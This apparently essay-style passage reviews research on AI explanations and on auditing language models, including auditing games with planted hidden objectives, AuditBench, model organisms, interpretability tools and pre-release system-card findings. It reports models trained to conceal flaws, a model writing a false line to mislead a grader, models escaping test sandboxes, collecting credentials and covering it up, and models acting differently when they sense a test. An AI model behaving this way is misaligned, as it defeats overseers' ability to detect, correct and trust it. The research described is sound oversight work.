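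The same study also contains evidence in favour of readable models. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its formula and noticed the high value it placed on bathrooms. Like Caruana's team, they were studying the model itself, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A readable model can therefore help its developers find a flaw yet make its users less likely to notice the resulting errors.

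### Explanations that make people agree

Many earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people defer to it would have improved their results, whether or not it helped them to judge its advice. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

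Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words. About 100 people completed each version.

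For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer did not significantly change their accuracy, which was 88 per cent, and explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks. Even explanations written by a person did not significantly help.

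In the beer and logic tasks, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference hidden by the averages. The loss of accuracy when the AI is wrong matters more for detecting accidents. But in the book review task, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes in that task were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious errors taught participants to rely on it less. The researchers also tried giving arguments for the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to follow doubtful advice but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

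### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with explanations, which were highlighted areas on images, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

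A normal model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate this loss, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2023). Yet the explanations showed what was wrong. They highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians therefore had the evidence but failed at the third of the five steps, recognising the problem.

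Other clinical studies also suggest that explanations add little to the AI's advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a saliency map. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was statistically significant. The review rated eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of them measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 people who were not medical experts, and all three could rise without anyone catching more mistakes.

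In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants detected about 60 per cent of infections with AI support, compared with 10 per cent when they used a standard clinical rule. One of the three groups saw information about the AI's performance but no explanation of its individual predictions, and all three groups did almost equally well. The results therefore support using the AI but, despite the paper's title, give no reason to think that the explanations caused the improvement.

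Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and that of very experienced readers from 82 to 46 per cent. According to the review, fluent text from a language model could plausibly be even more persuasive, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly. If highlighted words already increase agreement with wrong answers, developers should not assume that a well-written paragraph will make users more critical.

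### Writing a rule that requires explanations

These results make it difficult to write a good legal duty to explain. The EU's data protection law refers to a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but gives developers little guidance on what counts as one. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week attempt to write a clearer policy. Each week for seven weeks, a sociology student drafted a policy and a computer-science student tried to comply with it, using models for tasks such as detecting breast cancer or predicting loan defaults. Senior researchers advised both students. The computer-science student also looked for loopholes by designing bad models and bad explanations that met the requirements.

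Simple requirements caused trouble. An early draft required the "confidence" of each output, which could have meant the model's own estimate, its general accuracy or a score from the explanation software. When a later draft relied on "industry best practices", the engineers replied that no agreed standard existed. Another draft requirement limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type. That was easy to check, but it left too little room for information and ruled out most graphs, so the team dropped it.

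The team also found that the right evidence depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone refused a loan may want grounds to contest the decision, while a doctor needs to know when to distrust a prediction. A SHAP chart is evidence that a company produced an explanation, but not that anyone understood it. By week six, the team had concluded that developers would often need studies with people to show that explanations worked. Even so, the week-seven draft specified the audiences, the content and an eighth-grade reading level but did not require proof that the explanations worked.

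Nahar and colleagues are optimistic because two students with limited experience produced much better drafts within two months. That is encouraging about drafting, but the apartment experiments show why a study with people would also need to be specified carefully. Participants who saw the short formula would have passed a test of their understanding of the model, but they were worse at correcting its large error. A rule meant to prevent accidents would have to require a test that includes wrong outputs and compares how many of them people catch with and without an explanation. The regulator would also have to choose the errors, since a company could otherwise pick obvious ones.

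### Short tasks and real inspections

Most participants in the apartment and review experiments were laypeople doing a brief online job. They spent about 17 seconds on each beer review and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Doctors seldom receive such prompt feedback, but they have training and can order another test. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians, though with written cases and no patient at risk. Evidence from deployed clinical software is needed to show how people behave over months of routine use.

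The mistakes in these experiments were also unusually frequent. The AI was wrong about 16 per cent of the beer reviews, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong. Users of a system that fails once in several thousand cases may be less alert than the participants were, and an experiment of ordinary length cannot measure that. Some experiments also make errors unusually obvious. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* deliberately used extreme examples of unsafe advice, and gave the same explanations for safe and unsafe recommendations. Its results may not apply to borderline advice, or to explanations that change when the advice is bad.

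The largest gap is between these users and the people who build models. Developers can run thousands of inputs, compare several versions of a model and retrain it to test a suspicion, whereas most participants saw a single fixed explanation for each case. Experiments with specialist auditors come closer to what developers do. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and relied partly on visits from a priest. A doctor who saw this in the explanation for one dying patient might find it sensible, and the prediction might be correct. A developer studying the whole model could ask how it would perform in a hospital where priests visit every patient.

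## Experiments in which auditors search for a deliberately planted flaw

Specialist auditors should find more flaws than volunteers do, but it is hard to measure how many more because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's flaws. Researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour into a language model, ask auditors who do not know what it is to identify it, and score their answers. Researchers can also measure how much each tool helps by giving auditors different tools. They call the altered models "model organisms", a term from biology, and the exercise an "auditing game".

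### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. Developers train such models partly with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement to score their answers. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents that presented these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

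The model began to exploit the other five as well. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents described them as earning high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. At first it stated this objective freely when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so they also trained it never to reveal the objective.

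The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded. They found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of the data from differences in skill or in access to the model, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

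The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, each of which tends to be active in particular contexts. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features until one led to the crucial documents. Although this looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model would not disclose, Anthropic's researchers later found the crucial documents equally well by typing the same sentence into a program that searches documents by meaning, without using anything from inside the model.

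The sparse autoencoder had an advantage when the search started from a symptom. A search based on a recipe for an omelette with chocolate returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched those features off and on and confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate. After a real accident, investigators often have a strange output but don't know which words to search for.

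Anthropic later repeated the game with an automated auditor that could not see the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor identified the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had a new tool that translates activations into sentences, and in less than 3 per cent when it had only other interpretability tools. Although the sentences are sometimes false and the auditor still failed in most attempts, the result is good evidence that activations can reveal a flaw that a model's answers do not.

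### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human auditors cannot repeat an experiment once they know the planted flaw, and tests on one model cannot show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. They chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes only the listed tests while presenting it as a complete solution. They installed each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each version not to disclose the behaviour, again in two ways, the stronger of which directly penalised disclosures.

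The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool. At the end of each attempt it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
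| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box techniques. In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside the usual chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. In the third, the model writes what the user might say next, which can reveal the kind of conversation it was trained on. The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without it, the same techniques succeeded in about 35 per cent of runs, no more often than ordinary chat did.

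White-box tools helped only with the easier models, although in theory inspection should be most valuable when a model's outputs reveal little. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against disclosure, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training. The investigator succeeded with them in 22.2 per cent of runs on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

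Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools beforehand by checking whether their outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in those checks did not help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the investigator did not always use the tools it had. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

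Some tools also misled the investigator. Honesty steering, which adds a pattern of activations associated with honest answers, often made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those instead. In other cases the investigator had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. For the model that wrote code only for the listed tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about input and output formats in programming competitions, but the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. The hospital clinicians who saw that a biased model was relying on bone density also failed to draw a conclusion from the evidence.

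A suitable tool can still make a large difference. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It succeeded in 15 runs by prefilling with a helper model, so it did not need to look inside the model.

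### When a tool only prompts the model better

Comparisons between white-box tools and ordinary chat can overstate the tools' advantage. If an auditor used a white-box tool to find a flaw that a better prompt would also have exposed, the tool would wrongly get credit for revealing something internal. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder, where elicitation means getting a model to disclose what it has learned.

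They controlled for it by deciding in advance what the models would disclose. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy based on ten facts, such as the level of human oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. A typical rule might depend on low oversight, no logging and a risk above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their answers with the true rule. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different facts, such as the user's trust score. The rest had no training in explanation.

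An automated auditor received ten examples of a model's answers, wrote down the rule it inferred, and used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. Depending on the condition, it also received the model's explanation or the output of one white-box tool. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No trained explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
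|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were faithful, asking for them worked best. When they were absent or misleading, only gradients and relevance patching improved on the ten examples alone, by about three to five points. Relevance patching is related to gradients and also scores how much each fact contributed to the answer. The other white-box tools mostly picked up which facts the model had read and gave little indication of which ones affected its decision.

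Zhong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on what a white-box tool can add for the best possible auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

*I* is the information the tool provides about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already has from the examples and the explanation. It ranges from 0 to about 0.69, as in the earlier bound on testing. A tool that only repeats what the auditor could learn by asking has an *I* of 0 and cannot improve accuracy. A five-point gain in accuracy requires an *I* of at least 0.005.

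For models without trained explanations, relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The auditor often identified risk as a factor but not the threshold of 70, so its predictions improved much less in accuracy. An investigator who only needs to know where to look might therefore benefit more from the tool than the accuracy figures in the table suggest.

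However, a simple program was given the form of the rules, tried rules of that form, and took a vote among those that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1 on the same models, nearly as good as gradients, without using explanations or internals, so knowing what kind of flaw to expect helped about as much as access to the model's internals.

### Biases in medical answers

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that training some of the Pando models to output a single yes or no had damaged their ability to do anything else. When an auditor asked one of these models for a reason, it gave none, whereas an ordinary model would have written something the auditor could examine. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, which restored much of the lost ability.

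The researchers then built a more realistic set of models by adding one of three biases to a general language model that answered medical questions. One bias favoured diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favoured low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on their written reasoning. An automated auditor saw ten biased answers from each model, questioned it further and described the bias it suspected. A separate model scored each description from 1 to 5.

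Across 163 models, auditors were best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21. So the tools did not reliably make up for the weakness of ordinary questioning.

Success was easier to predict from how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias when it chose the biased answer. That rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the scores of auditors who lacked white-box tools. The three biases differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the written reasoning caused the success, but it is a plausible explanation. It would mean that a black-box audit of this kind depends heavily on whether the model writes down what influenced it.

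### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested white-box tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected answers, then edit the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma model to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" suggested a range that the code did not use, and when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

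Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to set a test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and a tool of the kind Anthropic used in its repeated game. None of the tools improved its predictions. They didn't help models from two other companies either, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't change the result. A weak investigator might explain the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench, but that explanation is less convincing here.

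The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but left out the connection between them. The tool that writes sentences explicitly linked cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to find because they put something out of place in the activations, such as reward models in the middle of a recipe. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, so nothing was out of place.

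White-box tools might still suggest causes that nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the sentence-writing tool had done this. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked them for possible causes. The models' first three guesses included the published cause at least 60 per cent of the time.

Their test is biased against the tools because it includes only behaviour that editing the prompt can reliably change. Anyone who can run the model could make such an edit and see what happens, usually in an investigation that costs one or two dollars. The test also excludes behaviour that appears in fewer than 30 per cent of answers to a prompt. Many serious accidents are much rarer than that, and for some there may be no simple edit to try.

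### How much access auditors need

These results are relevant to the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Their argument is that greater access lets auditors do much more than read activations. With gradients, auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make a model fail, and can find strings of apparent nonsense that no person would think of typing. They can also train the model further, and use documents and training data to design tests and trace a problem to its source.

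Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Conversations with the model can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. The auditor would have stronger evidence that the model treats conservative and liberal users alike if its activations did not distinguish between them. But a capable model probably does register a user's politics, and Pando's results show that finding a fact in a model's activations is weak evidence that the fact affects its answers.

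The most direct reply came from mathbabe, an algorithm auditor who works mainly with black-box methods. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that the people who repair the system should find out why. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest. In audits, mathbabe examines all the available records of how a system has treated real people, rather than inventing test cases.

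That approach suits systems that screen loan or job applicants, because they make many similar decisions. It is less useful for an unreleased AI agent, which has no records of past decisions. Historical records can also hide the flaw, as they did with asthma in the pneumonia project.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because the results come from the system itself, and asks in which contexts auditors need more. The evidence so far suggests that permission to read activations is not the most urgent addition. In AuditBench, Pando and the tests on natural behaviour, most tools that read activations added little or nothing to good questioning. Anthropic's repeated game is the main exception.

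Auditors still need more than a public chat window. The best techniques in AuditBench require an auditor to write the beginning of a model's answer or bypass the chat format, which ordinary users usually cannot do. In Anthropic's original game, the successful teams relied on training data, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. None of these experiments fully tried the attacks and further training that Casper and colleagues consider among the main benefits of white-box access, so their broader argument remains largely untested.

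Developers object to deeper access mainly because their models or trade secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface that never releases the weights, or having them work on the developer's premises, much as international nuclear inspectors work on site. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under similar legal duties. An audit report should state what access the auditors had, because a finding of no problems means much less if they could only use the chat window.

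### Planted and natural flaws

The success rates in these games would be more useful if planted flaws were as hard to find as natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show that the difficulty depends heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily white-box tools revealed a quirk still varied widely between methods.

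Researchers usually add a flaw after a model's normal training, using data concentrated on that flaw. Szablewski and colleagues also tried mixing the flaw into the data for a late stage of normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. The auditing tools often did worse on these models. They generally did far worse on models that had learned the flaw by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. This suggests that the usual planted flaws are too easy to find.

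But when Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models, one white-box tool, which converts activations into likely next words, tended to reveal more in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Crude training can damage a model in ways that make its flaw harder to read. Results for their medical models were mixed. A similar tool revealed more in models with the race bias if they had kept more medical knowledge, but less in models with the gender bias if they had kept more of their ability to chat.

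Training a model not to disclose a planted flaw makes the flaw harder to find than many natural ones. Most accidents involve systems that nobody has trained to hide a flaw, so a direct question may expose the problem. Flaws could be even harder to find in a model that recognised an audit and changed its behaviour in response.

The games are too easy in another respect, because the auditors know there is something to find. All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator is instructed to look for one. The success rates therefore do not measure how often it would report a flaw in a sound model. An auditor of a real system who had ten suspicions would have to work out which, if any, were true.

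## Looking inside frontier models before release

Anthropic inspects its models before releasing them and publishes some of the results in system cards. These models have no planted flaw to check the findings against, so how much readers should trust a finding depends on how the tool that produced it works.

### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of activations for every word or part of a word. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed pattern of numbers, and the autoencoder calculates how much of each pattern to include. Training minimises this loss:

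loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

Here *x* is the original list and *x̂* is the version rebuilt from the features, so ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. Each *f* is the amount of one feature and cannot be negative. The researchers choose λ, which sets the penalty for using features.

Suppose a list has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features: "recipes" (1, 0), "chocolate" (0, 1) and "chocolate recipes" (0.6, 0.8). Three units of "recipes" plus four of "chocolate" rebuild the list exactly, but so do five units of "chocolate recipes". If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature, even if the language model handles recipes and chocolate separately.

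A person or another model names each feature separately from the calculation, by reading the texts in which it is most active and guessing what they have in common. The dictionary may also lack a feature for what an investigator needs to find.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, on which some saliency maps also failed. Their title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got apparent brain responses because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Likewise, if each of 100,000 features has a one in 1,000 chance of seeming to match some odd behaviour, about 100 will seem to match it by coincidence.

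### Steering

Steering tests whether a feature affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. Researchers add the feature's pattern to the activations while the model is running, or remove it, and compare the outputs. In the example above, removing "chocolate" changes (3, 4) to (3, 0). To add a pattern *d* to activations *h*, Anthropic's researchers have used the rule

new *h* = *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × *d* / ‖*d*‖

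where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the list, here √(3² + 4²) = 5, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.2, the rule adds one unit of "chocolate" and gives (3, 5).

Any strong enough change to a model's internal activity will disrupt its behaviour. If researchers alter a feature and the behaviour changes, that alone is weak evidence that the feature was responsible. They therefore repeat the experiment with a random or meaningless pattern of similar strength. If that has the same effect, the feature may have nothing to do with the result.

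### Describing activations in words

Researchers train activation oracles, the question-answering models from AuditBench, on questions whose answers are already known, such as what a model's instructions said. They can't train the oracles this way on questions about a model's unspoken reasons, because nobody has a list of those reasons to check answers against.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not need known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the describer, receives a list of activations and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the rebuilder, tries to reproduce the list from those paragraphs alone. Training improves both by minimising the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,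 where *h* is the original list and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one.

The researchers report the result as a fraction:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean list)

A rebuilder that always produced the mean list would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of ordinary text, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

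A description can score highly without being true, because training rewards any words that help the rebuilder. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the describer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. A false detail like this can still point the rebuilder towards the right list because it is closely related to the subject. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related falsehoods harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

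The two copies might also have developed a private code, in which words didn't have their usual meaning. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code. They advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. However, they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text in front of the model, because claims about what the model was "thinking" can't be checked against any text.

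Steering provides a partial check on these descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet about someone who grabbed a carrot, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and adjusted other words to match. They used the rebuilder to convert both versions into activations, then steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, sometimes with clumsy results, so the description had captured some but not all of what influenced the next line.

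### A fault in the training data

The clearest practical success involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently treated the user as a non-native English speaker. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

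This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Inspection had traced the fault to data that a developer can correct, and the search confirmed the diagnosis independently of the tool.

The tools also helped explain why Opus 4.6 failed to mention a conflicting result. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output, supported this account. References to deception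 appeared only as the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. A developer who knows this can train the model to mention conflicting results.

### Signs of concealment

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic found a training transcript in which the model had to write a script without using macros (stored sets of commands). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, while the model's written output contained none of this. A careful reader of the script could have seen that the line was false, but the descriptions added evidence that it was not an innocent mistake.

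Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in a simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model to match. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random pattern. This is evidence that the reward influenced the model's answer, at least in this artificial setting.

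Early versions of Mythos Preview also broke out of restricted test environments, collected login credentials and covered up what they had done. *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that these behaviours were much rarer in the final version. It also reports that, in white-box analysis, representations of positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act more impulsively.

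In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. In Google DeepMind's terms, such accidents would be misalignment rather than mistakes. The distinction affects the remedy, because telling a model that an action is forbidden will not help much if it already represents the action as forbidden.

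### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A developer's tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the description of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

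To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points in each transcript and had the describer translate the activations at each one. They counted the transcript as test-aware if a second model judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. This rule can overstate how common awareness is. If each description had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count by accident (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. As one would expect if the method works, signs of awareness were more common in tests than in real use, and less common after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

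Anthropic found unspoken awareness of being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests of Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the card, reports that Anthropic regarded the rate as low. Anthropic still released the model, but only to selected customers.

Models may also recognise during training that a program is scoring them. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic estimated that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes contained signs of this, and that in about 0.5 per cent the model used the idea to its advantage. The model speculated about satisfying a grader in its written reasoning in only about 0.1 per cent. Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the Mythos 5 card gives much higher figures, 24 and 6 per cent, but these come from coding tasks that Anthropic considered especially easy to exploit, so they do not show that the problem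 grew. The awareness affected how Mythos 5 presented its work more than it affected the code.

Anthropic's latest cards use a stricter measure. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's activations connected the idea of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the cards that the share of transcripts reaching that score was 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. These figures are not comparable with the 29 per cent for Mythos Preview, which counted transcripts where the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

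### What happened when researchers suppressed it

Developers need to measure how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour as well as how often it occurs, because the share of test-aware transcripts does not show how inaccurate the tests are. Suppose that 43 per cent of transcripts are test-aware and contain no misbehaviour, while the model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the rest. The audit will record a misbehaviour rate of 0.57 per cent. If the model would also have misbehaved in 1 per cent of the test-aware situations had it thought they were real, the true rate is 1 per cent. If it would have misbehaved in 5 per cent of them, the true rate is 2.72 per cent, nearly five times the measured one. These rates are invented for illustration.

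Anthropic used steering to suppress the activation patterns that Opus 4.6 associates with being tested, then ran its automated audit again. The system card, quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions from operators, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that the model might cooperate with misuse more readily in deployment than the tests suggested.

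The commentary also offered a more benign explanation, that a model may recognise a malicious request partly by checking whether the situation looks staged. Suppressing that check would then make the model worse at spotting misuse, without showing that it behaves well only when observed. The commentary suggested this should be easy to test. Anthropic published the card with the model in February 2026, so the result qualified the company's conclusions but did not prevent the release.

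Opus 4.8 gave a similar result. With the patterns suppressed, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, and it more often deceived users unprompted and left out important information. But when Anthropic suppressed a meaningless pattern as a control, the model's written mentions of being tested fell about as much as when it suppressed one of the real patterns. Some of the changes may therefore have come from disturbing the network in general.

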